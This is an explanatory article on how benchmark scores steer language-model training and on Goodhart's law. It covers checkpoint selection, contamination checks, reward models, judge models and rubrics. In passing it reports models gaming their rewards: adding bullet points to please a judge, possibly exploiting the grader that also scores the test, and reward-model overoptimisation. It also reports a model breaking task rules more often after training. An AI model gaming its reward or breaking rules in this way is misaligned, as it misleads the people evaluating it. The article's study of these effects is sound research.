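# How benchmarks shape the training of language models, and what that does to their reasoning and factual accuracy

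## How does a test score come to shape a model?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. The companies and institutes that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use benchmarks to assess finished models and, throughout development, to decide what to do next. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) opens with the claim that "we can only improve what we measure". Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target.

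Developers need an arithmetic test to tell whether a change improved a model's arithmetic, but if they care only about that test, the model may end up good at it and little else. Whether the test is more likely to improve the model or narrow it depends on how developers use the score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies, argues that benchmarks help to shape what they measure, because they continuously influence how developers train and apply models.

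Test scores shape a model in five ways. Developers use scores to choose data and architecture in small experiments, and later to choose among versions of the model. They add training data that resembles a test. They use the test's scorer, or a copy of it, to compute the reward in training. After release, a high rank brings customers, investment and attention, which affect what developers work on next.

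### From raw text to a released model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining sets the parameters. The training algorithm works through trillions of tokens, compares the model's prediction with the token that comes next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely.

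Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is easy to trace through training because the institute published its data and intermediate versions as well as the final models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, pretrained the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, on about 5.5 trillion tokens. They followed this with midtraining, a much shorter stage on material richer in mathematics, code and question answering, and then extended the model to long documents. Post-training prepared the model to answer people's questions. The model first learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learned from pairs of a better and a worse answer (preference tuning). Finally, in reinforcement learning, it attempted tasks, and the algorithm used a numerical reward to determine which attempts to make more likely. The stages before post-training took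 47 of the roughly 56 days of work.

Benchmark scores influence pretraining through the people who choose the model's training text and architecture. The pretraining calculation itself does not use the scores.

### Choosing the data and the architecture

A full pretraining run costs too much to repeat with ten different recipes, so developers train small models on the candidate recipes, test them, and use the winning recipe for the large model. But small models often score no better than chance on hard benchmarks, and even when they score higher, the difference between two recipes can be smaller than the noise. Ettinger and colleagues built a suite of benchmarks, OlmoBaseEval, to address these problems. They averaged scores over clusters of tasks that test similar abilities, devised substitute measures that show differences between small models, and either ran more examples of the noisy tasks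 or removed those tasks. Removing a noisy task is sensible, but if it was the only test of an ability, that ability no longer influences the choice of data.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes how NVIDIA used benchmark scores to decide how much Indian-language text to include in training Super, a model of 120 billion parameters that it wanted to improve in those languages. It first tried shares of 10%, 20% and 30% on the smaller Lightning model, training on 200 billion tokens each time. The average score over four benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 63.1, 64.6 and 65.6 respectively. Because the 10% share gave a gain of 17.6 points, compared with 20.1 at 30%, NVIDIA used 10% for Super, calling it a practical allocation rather than the best possible one. Super's scores then rose by 5 to 10 points on all five Indian-language benchmarks that NVIDIA ran. The four benchmarks used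 to choose the share cover knowledge, science and school mathematics, so the choice did not take into account how well the model writes in a language such as Tamil.

Developers also use test scores to choose between architectures. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a new design with the older Olmo 3 at the same size, trained with about the same amount of text and computing. The new design scores 55.1 against 54.6 on mathematics tests and 32.4 against 30.9 on code. Its developers ran no held-out benchmarks (tests set aside during development) before release, so those tests, at least, cannot have influenced the design.

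Gaps of half a point raise the question of how far to trust a score, and there are two separate things to ask. Reliability is how little a score changes through chance when someone repeats the measurement. Validity is how far the score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Suppose that model A answers 60% of real users' questions well and model B 50%, and that a developer has two tests and runs each of them three times:

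| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users' questions answered well (%) | 60 | 50 |
| Test X, three runs | 52, 52, 53 | 68, 67, 68 |
| Test Y, three runs | 66, 51, 63 | 58, 43, 49 |

Test X is reliable but invalid. Its scores barely change between runs, but it ranks the worse model first every time, perhaps because it favours long answers. Test Y is unreliable but right on average, with mean scores of 60 for A and 50 for B. A developer who ran it once might well see B at 58 and A at 51. Averaging more runs fixes this problem with Test Y, but repeating Test X only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

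### Choosing among checkpoints

During training, developers save copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and the last one is not always the best. In one late stage of Super's training, NVIDIA found that scores on different benchmarks improved at different speeds, and that some peaked within a few steps and then fell. It therefore used scores to schedule the training as well as to decide when to stop. It split the stage in two, starting with the abilities that improve quickly and weighting the remaining steps towards those that improve slowly.

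The clearest example of selection by benchmark in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* is a specialist model that NVIDIA trained to crop, zoom and rotate images. NVIDIA chose among its checkpoints by their accuracy on three image benchmarks, V\*, HRBench8K and BabyVision. The specialist then served as a teacher for Super. Super answered prompts, and training moved its token probabilities towards the specialist's. NVIDIA also included V\* and BabyVision in its published results for the finished model.

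Choosing the best of several checkpoints by their scores on a test selects partly for ability and partly for luck on that test, so the published score tends to be a little high even if no test questions enter the training data. The effect is probably small in this case, because the finished model is a student of the chosen checkpoint rather than the checkpoint itself, and it trails a competitor, Qwen3.8 Flash-Next, on both tests. NVIDIA recognises a related danger. If test questions have leaked into the training data, the benchmarks used to choose a checkpoint mislead the developer, who may release a worse model.

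Choosing a model by its score also requires deciding which score to use. Factual accuracy here means the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and the rate of false statements is the share that it answers incorrectly. The two would add up to 100% if models answered everything, but a model can also abstain by declining to answer or replying that it does not know. If one model gets 45 of 100 questions right and 55 wrong, and another gets 25 right and 20 wrong and abstains on the other 55, the first has the higher accuracy but makes nearly three times as many false statements.

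Real models can rank differently on accuracy and hallucination. NVIDIA ran several on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and resistance to hallucination (presenting a plausible false statement as fact). A version of DeepSeek V4 Flash had an accuracy of 45.0%, against 26.2% for Nemotron 3.5 Super. On the non-hallucination rate, where higher is better, the DeepSeek model scored 4.1 and Super scored 70.0. A developer choosing between two such checkpoints would pick a different one depending on which score they used, and that choice would affect every user.

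### Adding data that resembles the test

A developer who sees a weak score will usually train the model more on the abilities the test measures. NVIDIA did this for financial analysis, targeting the abilities measured by Finance Agent, a benchmark from the evaluation company Vals.ai. It built a training environment that simulates a workplace, with tools for searching and reading American companies' filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission and for submitting an answer with its sources. The model used the same tools in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and evaluation.

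NVIDIA then compared its existing questions with Vals.ai's list of categories and filled the gaps with machine-written questions, varying the company, the type of form and the reporting period. Other models solved the questions in the same environment, which gave NVIDIA verified worked examples. It used each question for either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, depending on the question's difficulty. These reinforcement-learning tasks were built to resemble a benchmark, and NVIDIA describes them openly. Their effect is hard to judge because the main results table has no Finance Agent score.

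*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) does report scores for similar work. Its developers trained the model by reinforcement learning on a simulated server, with tasks that take several rounds of tool use, and its score on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of such tool use, rose from about 48 to 56.

Researchers call this training on the test task. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) distinguishes it from contamination, in which the test's own questions or answers get into the training data. Developers try to prevent contamination. NVIDIA, for example, checked its post-training data against 30 benchmarks. It reduced each training sample to its problem statement and shortlisted likely matches by shared wording and similar meaning. A language model then judged each shortlisted pair, and NVIDIA removed the severe cases. The 20,671 samples it removed made up only 0.09% of the data,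 but they matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6% of the questions NVIDIA checked against.

The filter catches most copied questions but misses some. When NVIDIA planted disguised copies of questions from two benchmarks, the judge caught 87.5% of one set and 79.1% of the other, with a single false alarm. This type of filter can't be used to assess the finance questions, and isn't meant to, because they are new questions of a familiar type. Whether they teach the model finance or only prepare it for the benchmark depends on whether it also gets better at financial work that looks nothing like the benchmark.

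### Turning the scorer into the reward

In the three routes so far a person reads a score and then acts. In reinforcement learning the score enters the training calculation itself.

In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) describe a fairly direct case of scores shaping a model. They work at Surge AI, which makes training tasks, and they trained NVIDIA's model on five of the company's datasets, one at a time. The model attempts each task several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt. If one attempt in four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the successful attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. If all the attempts earn the same reward, each gets 0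 and the model can't learn from the comparison, so Mehta and Chen drop the group.

What the model learns therefore depends on where the reward comes from. For the coding tasks, the reward was 1 if the program passed every hidden test and 0 otherwise. This is a verifiable reward, as is a reward for matching the correct final answer in mathematics. Most of what people ask of a chatbot can't be checked this way. Scoring free-form answers that have no single correct string is called open-ended evaluation, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes ways to do it. Human experts give the best judgements but are slow and expensive. A judge model, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers, is fast and cheap, but its biases affect the results. Developers often give the judge a rubric, a written list of grading criteria. They can also train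 a reward model, which predicts the answers people prefer and turns that prediction into a reward. NVIDIA used one to improve Super's conversation.

For two of their datasets, Mehta and Chen came close to using the benchmark itself as the reward. Surge AI has its own benchmarks, including Chartography, which tests chart reading, and GDP.pdf, which tests question answering about business documents. The same judge model graded answers in training and in the final test, and in training it used the benchmark's own prompt. The questions were different, because they had removed every training chart and document that matched one in the tests.

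The resemblance goes down to the arithmetic. An answer passes GDP.pdf only if it meets every criterion in the rubric. The training reward was

(*c* + *w* · *a*) / (1 + *w*), with *w* = 0.5,

where *c* is the share of criteria met and *a* is 1 if the answer meets them all and 0 otherwise. On a ten-criterion rubric, going from eight criteria to nine lifts the reward from 0.53 to 0.60. Going from nine to ten lifts it from 0.60 to 1. The last criterion is worth six times as much as the one before it, which is what a developer would want if the benchmark gives no credit for nine out of ten. A user might have been happy with nine.

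After training, the model's score rose from 10.4% to 24.2% on GDP.pdf and from 39.4% to 50.6% on Chartography. In a smaller second run of Chartography, the untrained model scored 36.0%, but the gain was 11.3 points, close to the 11.2 in the first run, so the gain looks more reliable than the level. An audit of GDP.pdf by AI models judged 49 of its criteria to be broken and the grading instruction for another 27 to need clarifying. With the corrections, the two GDP.pdf scores became 12.4% and 31.0%. Repeat runs with the published rubrics would not have revealed this validity problem.

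The chart-trained model also gained 6.5 points on ChartMuseum, a benchmark from another group, and 1.4 on a third chart benchmark, where the margin of error includes zero. Without the tools for running code and cropping images that it had used in training, it gained 0.2 points on Chartography itself. This suggests that it learned more about using those tools on charts than about reading charts. But the version that Mehta and Chen trained to follow complicated written instructions gained 8.3 points on an outside benchmark with a different judge model, so at least some of the benefit doesn't depend on the scorer used in training. Surge AI has a commercial interest in such gains, so outside replication would be useful.

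One comparison shows directly that a model learns what its reward measures. AutomationBench tests office work done through software tools, and each task has rules that the model must not break. The document-trained model's pass rate rose by 8 points, although its training included no such tasks. It also broke at least one rule in 40.0% of tasks, up from 34.7%. The model trained on tool use had received a reward of zero or below whenever it changed something it should have left alone. Its rate of rule-breaking fell from 37.3% to 32.5%. Both models' pass rates rose, so pass rates alone would not reveal this difference.

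Skills that the reward doesn't measure can also get worse. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which covers the previous generation of NVIDIA's model, reports that training on a single environment severely lowered scores on other benchmarks, while training on all 21 at once produced steady gains. Mehta and Chen trained on single datasets and saw no such losses, but they tested each version almost entirely within the field it was trained on, where such losses would be unlikely to appear.

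Their graders also saw only the final answer or the final state of the simulated office, never the model's reasoning. This matters for the hope that better scores will bring more human-like reasoning. "Human-like reasoning" can mean that a model reaches the answers people reach, uses the concepts people use, or gives steps people can check, and people tend to confuse these senses. For example, many people say that 91 is a prime number because it looks like one, and a model that says the same is human-like in its answer. A model that looks for factors is using a human concept, whatever answer it gives. A model that writes "7 × 13 = 91, so no" has given a step that anyone can check, even if it had memorised the answer and added the step afterwards. Rewarding correct final answers encourages human concepts and checkable steps only where they happen to help with the answer.

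Some rewards do depend slightly on the reasoning. When NVIDIA trained a specialist model for video, it gave no reward to a response whose reasoning lacked the proper opening and closing markers, and took off up to 5% when the reasoning ran long. These rules cover only format and length, so they don't penalize unsound reasoning.

### Release and rank

Once a model is released, it appears on leaderboards, which publicly rank models by benchmark score or by votes. On the best known, Chatbot Arena, users enter any prompt, compare two models' answers and vote. The votes are used to calculate each model's Elo score, a type of rating also used for chess players. Liu and colleagues show in a simulation that trying to raise such a rating can narrow a model's skills.

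A ranking like this can determine what a developer works on. NVIDIA aimed the last round of Super's main training at image and video tasks and at chat quality, for which it gives the example of "LMArena-style evaluations". LMArena is another name for Chatbot Arena. Nearly a third of the prompts in that round went to a teacher that NVIDIA had trained on human preferences.

How a higher rank leads to more money is less well documented. Chen and colleagues use a mathematical model in which a developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of the effort it puts into the benchmark. They assume that a higher rank never brings a smaller reward, and the rewards they have in mind are more users and more visibility. The assumption is reasonable, but they do not support it with measurements. Eriksson and colleagues observe that benchmarks play a central part in marketing new models, and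 they cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark. If the estimate is right, it indicates what a good score was worth to OpenAI, but not what the score brought in.

A model's rank can also depend on chance or on how the leaderboard corrects its scores. On the arena's text leaderboard, with the usual correction for writing style, Nemotron 3.5 Super scores 1420 and NVIDIA's older and much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 1426. The margins of error are 12 and 7 points, so the order could be chance. Ultra leads by 32 points with no correction, while Super leads by 55 with a correction for factuality. A developer that works towards a higher rank is therefore also working towards whichever correction the leaderboard displays first.

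## Does a more reliable evaluation produce a better model?

A more reliable benchmark helps developers choose training data, although the evidence comes from experiments that judge models by their scores on that same benchmark. When a scorer supplies the reward in training, greater accuracy does not always lead to a better model. Two judge models that pick the better answer equally often can have very different effects on the models trained on their rewards.

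### Choosing a corpus with small models

Developers who use small models to choose training data seldom find out whether they chose correctly, because they would also have to train the large model on the data they rejected. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this for 25 collections of text, or corpora. On each corpus, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and repeated each size with three random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the text. The resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. The team tested them on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

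For every pair of corpora, they then checked whether the one that scored higher with small models also scored higher with 1-billion-parameter models. They call the share of pairs for which it did the decision accuracy. Suppose that four corpora get these scores:

| Corpus | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 61 |
| B | 38 | 58 |
| C | 35 | 51 |
| D | 33 | 54 |

Four corpora make six pairs. At both the small and large model sizes, A beats the other three and B beats C and D, but the order of C and D differs between them. The decision accuracy is 5/6, or 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

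In the real experiment, models of 150 million parameters got about 80% of the pairs right, so a developer who relied on them would choose the worse corpus in about one pair out of five. Some of these mistakes matter more than others, because the two corpora may be nearly equal or far apart in quality, but decision accuracy counts them all the same. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of a more elaborate method, which fits a curve to the scores of several small models and extends it to the large one. None did better for the same amount of computing.

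The benchmarks also differed greatly in how much computing they needed to rank the corpora usefully. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, ranked them fairly well with about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that the large models needed. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, ranked them little better than guessing until the team used partly trained versions of the large models.

### Signal and noise

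Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used the same models to work out why some benchmarks are better guides than others. They define signal as how widely a benchmark spreads the scores of different models, and noise as how much one model's score moves between checkpoints near the end of training:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score of all the models

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few scores / mean of those scores

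The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. In the example above, the small models' scores run from 33 to 40 with a mean of 36.5, so the signal is 7/36.5, or 0.19. If the noise is 0.02, the ratio is about 10. If the noise is 0.10, the ratio is about 2, and a model's score typically moves by three or four points from one checkpoint to the next. The developer could then learn very little from the two-point gap between C and D.

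Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.791 with decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated with decision accuracy. This makes sense because a benchmark's ability to tell corpora apart depends on how far apart their scores are relative to how much each score fluctuates. When Heineman and colleagues predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model from those of smaller models, the error tended to be larger on benchmarks that were noisier for the large model (a correlation of 0.653).

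They then tried three ways of improving the ratio. One was to drop the noisy parts of a benchmark. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and keeping only the 16 subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Keeping six topics from AutoBencher, a machine-written benchmark, raised it by 5 points, so having more questions does not necessarily make a benchmark a better guide.

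Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may also be a sign of faulty questions. An earlier audit found 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contained errors, and ten of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. But chance alone would put about seven of them there, so the overlap is weak evidence, and developers who want to find wrong answer keys still have to read the questions.

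Another method was to average the scores of a model's last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one. When 60-million-parameter models were used to predict the results of 1-billion-parameter models, this raised decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. On most single benchmarks the change was a point or less, and on a few it was slightly negative. The method takes almost no extra work if the developer has already saved the checkpoints.

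The largest gains came from changing what the benchmark measures. Because small models get almost every hard question wrong, Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with bits per byte, a score that is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. For example, the answer "Paris" is five bytes long. A model that gives it a probability of 1/32 scores 5 bits, or 1 bit per byte, and a model that gives it 1/1,024 scores 10 bits, or 2 bits per byte. If both models give "London" a higher probability than "Paris", both are wrong and their accuracy is the same, but bits per byte shows that the first is closer.

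With models of 150 million parameters, this change improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks and raised it from 77.0% to 83.7% on the 30-benchmark average. Decision accuracy rose from 68.3% to 95.3% on MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, and from 51%, which is no better than guessing, to 90% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

Heineman and colleagues use the same measure for small and large models, so the 90% decision accuracy for mathematics means that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones. Magnusson and colleagues had tried a similar measure on small models but judged the large ones by whether they got the answers right. Decision accuracy rose from roughly chance to about 80% for code but stayed close to chance for mathematics, where it passed 80% only when they judged the large models by probability too. Models of 1 billion parameters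 may solve too few hard problems for their accuracy to be a fair target. Even so, the new measure has only been shown to make the mathematics test more predictable, and it may not pick the corpus that produces the better problem solver.

All these results have a similar limitation, because the large model counts as better if it scores higher on the same benchmark. Test X, the earlier example that ranked the worse model first in every run, could have an excellent signal-to-noise ratio. It could also have perfect decision accuracy if it misranked small and large models in the same way. When a developer already has good reason to trust a benchmark, averaging checkpoints and measuring probabilities can make its results more reliable with little extra compute.

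### Testing a reward model before using it

Free-form answers need a judge or a reward model, and judges can agree with each other without being accurate. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics do the same job and have the same weaknesses, although researchers in one field seldom cite the other. In one experiment, language models read a news article and a summary, then judged whether the article supported the summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. Yet all the language models tested matched the human ratings on only 70% to 74% of the summaries.

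Some of the apparent mistakes may be the raters' own. But an older model trained on such ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with them, compared with 0.50 at best for the language models, though part of that advantage may come from learning the raters' habits. Still, the experiment shows that two judges can agree closely without either predicting people's decisions well.

A more direct test is to give a reward model answers that are known to be right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,865 prompts on subjects such as facts, mathematics, safety and following exact instructions. About 70% are real users' prompts that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. For most prompts, the reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones, and passes if it scores the good one highest, so random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

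The team then tested whether a high score on RewardBench 2 predicts how useful a reward model is. They first used 113 reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several answers (16 in this test) and the reward model picks one. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the average result of its picks on seven other benchmarks was 0.87. Scores on the factual questions in RewardBench 2 were the best predictor.

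The relationship was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that a simpler form of preference tuning had reached with the same data. A very low RewardBench 2 score was a sign that training might go badly, but above a certain level, a higher score made little difference.

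Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. Their developers had built them from a different version of a language model than the one in training. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same base model, but a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was a poor source of rewards for Tulu 3 8B SFT. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the recipe of a top reward model to one's own model, instead of downloading that reward model.

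Best-of-N selection is less demanding for a reward model than reinforcement learning because the language model stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the language model changes in whatever direction earns more reward, so it may start to produce answers unlike any in the benchmark. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each setup, so their averages would not show a model that improved and then got worse.

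### Why an accurate reward model can be slow to train with

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between their scores. Suppose that a language model usually gives one of four answers to a question, and that two reward models score them as follows:

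| Answer | Reward model P | Reward model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Second worst | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Second best | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Best | 0.53 | 0.90 |

Reward model P ranks all six pairs of answers correctly, and reward model Q gets one wrong. But a training algorithm that subtracts the average reward gives the best answer +0.015 with P and +0.375 with Q, 25 times as much. This difference can arise even if both reward models use the whole range from 0 to 1, because P may give very high and very low scores only to answers that this language model almost never produces.

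Razin and colleagues measure the gaps by the reward variance, which is the variance of the rewards over the answers that the language model is likely to give. They prove a lower limit on the training time needed for a given improvement, and this limit is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance. P's variance in the example is about 1/655 of Q's, so the limit is nearly nine times as long with P, other things being equal. They also prove, for a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer, that training can be much slower with a perfectly accurate reward model than with an inaccurate one.

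They also tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They took a reward model that they treated as the truth and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. The resulting reward model had 100% accuracy but a variance of 0.111. Another reward model ranked 66% of the language model's own answers correctly and had a variance of 0.630. For the first few passes through the training prompts, the less accurate reward models raised the true reward faster than the perfectly accurate one with low variance.

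After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one the team deliberately built to be accurate and slow, so they make accuracy look more harmful than it normally would. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. With the less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall, a problem known as reward-model overoptimisation.

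The same reward model can have a high variance for one language model and a low variance for another. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues found that the best of four public reward models depended on which language model they trained. This could help explain why lineage mattered so much in Malik and colleagues' results. It also means that a leaderboard cannot identify the best reward model for every developer. The main weakness of the experiments is that they used a reward model as the "truth", so they measured how fast training raises the score on a known target, not whether people liked the answers more.

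### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two judge models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. On three benchmarks of paired answers, the two picked the better answer about equally often: 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1% of the time for RRM-32B, and 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2% for Qwen3-14B. The team then used each judge to train a copy of the same smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On outside benchmarks, the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the average score of the model trained with RRM-32B fell sharply.

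The judges' reasons differed more than their verdicts. Lai and colleagues give the example of a user who is upset because a presentation went badly. A judge may correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to a cold one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A model trained on that judge's rewards can earn more by adding bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. Depending on the benchmark, 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

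Lai and colleagues propose counting a judge's verdict as correct only if its reason matches too. Across seven judges, this stricter score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the average benchmark results of the models trained with those judges. A score based on verdicts alone correlated at 0.22 to 0.38.

The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Without it, correlations recalculated from the scores that Lai and colleagues published for the other six judges are 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for verdicts alone. Checking the reasons still gives a higher correlation on all three benchmarks, but six judges are too few to be confident about the size of the advantage. Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference explanations and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them, so the stricter score may partly measure how much a judge resembles Gemini, although the team checked Gemini's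 decisions against those of human annotators.

Better evidence comes from judges that they trained themselves. They rewarded one version for a correct verdict and another only for a correct verdict with a matching reason, and kept the other settings the same. They then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B, which had started with an average of 53.9 on eight benchmarks:

| Training of the judge | Average with an 8B judge | Average with a 14B judge |
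|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Rewarded for verdicts | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Training the smaller judge on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the model trained with it did slightly worse than the one trained with the original judge. When the team also rewarded matching reasons, the judge's accuracy was almost the same, at 89.8%, but the model trained with it gained about two points.

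The best model improved only on three benchmarks of open-ended conversation and instructions, which are scored by a judge model. Its score on one of them, Arena-Hard, rose from 26.5 to 60.2. It lost between 0.4 and 1.4 points on the five benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and exact instructions, where a key or a program can check the answer. The better judge therefore produced a model that other judge models prefer, but the results do not show whether users would prefer it.

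### Giving the judge a rubric

Another way to influence what a judge responds to is to give it a separate rubric for each question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models turn reference answers into rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. Each criterion is essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of the method, a judge model checks the criteria one by one, and the reward is

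reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls avoided.

One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Its rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that meets everything except the essential criterion on the safe dose earns 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that gives the right dose but leaves out the steps of the calculation (important) and a comment on one test result (optional) also earns 0.81. A wrong dose therefore lowers the score by the same amount as two gaps in the explanation, which is not what a doctor would want. In the second version of the method, the judge reads the whole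 rubric and gives one mark out of ten. This version did better overall, and Gunjal and colleagues note that fixed weights can be brittle.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with these rewards and tested the medical version on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. As a control, they trained the same model with a judge that gave a mark out of ten without a rubric. The rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher in relative terms. The science version scored up to 7% higher than its control on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. A single generic rubric for all questions, with criteria such as being concise and containing correct information, worked less well than a separate rubric for each question.

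The judge without a rubric also lacked the information in the reference answer, so this comparison doesn't show how much the rubric itself contributed. A smaller experiment helps to separate the two. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the judge had in training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the model's answer | 23.9 |
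| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |

Of the 12 points gained, 7.8 come from giving the judge a reference answer and 4.2 from turning that answer into a rubric. Rubrics written by a model did about as well as those written by people, provided the model had a good answer to work from. In a further test, removing the pitfalls (rubric items that describe mistakes) left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing a rubric cannot easily predict which mistakes another model will make.

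The same judge, gpt-4o-mini, awarded the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers. If a model learned to exploit that judge, for example by touching on every likely criterion without getting the details right, its reward and its test score could both rise. The GPQA-Diamond result is less open to this objection because the questions have fixed answers, but the gain there was much smaller.

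More recent work combines rubrics with other rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubrics, describes an experiment in which using verifiable rewards for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics for mathematics that deduct credit for false steps, which a check of the final answer would miss.

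Rubrics can contain mistakes, as the audit of GDP.pdf found. One example science question in Gunjal and colleagues' paper asks how "immulcifiers" affect whether substances dissolve. The word doesn't exist in chemistry, and the question's writer probably meant "emulsifiers". The model that wrote the rubric copied the word and made it an important criterion that the answer explain how immulcifiers work, with an example. An answer that confidently describes immulcifiers could therefore score higher than one that points out the mistake.

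## Why does a score come apart from what it measures once it is a target?

A rubric that rewards explanations of "immulcifiers" does little harm while a developer uses it to compare a few finished models. It does more harm when a training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce whatever the rubric rewards. Charles Goodhart described this kind of change in 1975, when he wrote about British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people try to use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell, after whom the similar Campbell's law is named, had published related ideas about social reforms in 1969.

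The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, about a measure that becomes a target, came later. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit that wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in a 1997 article about audits of British universities.

### Four forms of the law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a score can diverge from a goal. In the regressional form, the score is the quality being measured plus noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for noise that happened to raise the score. This happens when a developer releases the checkpoint with the best score.

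In the extremal form, score and quality rise together only within the range that people have observed. Suppose a reward model was trained on answers of 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones were usually better. Training a language model to score well on it might produce 3,000-word answers that nobody wants to read. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists two versions of this. The proxy may leave out a factor that dominates after optimisation, such as repetition in very long answers, or optimisation may create conditions in which a different rule applies, as when an answer grows so long that the software cuts it off.

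In the causal form, score and quality are correlated, but raising the score does not raise quality. Models that cite many sources may be more accurate because they have a search engine. If a model has no search engine, training it to add citations will increase the number of citations but not its accuracy.

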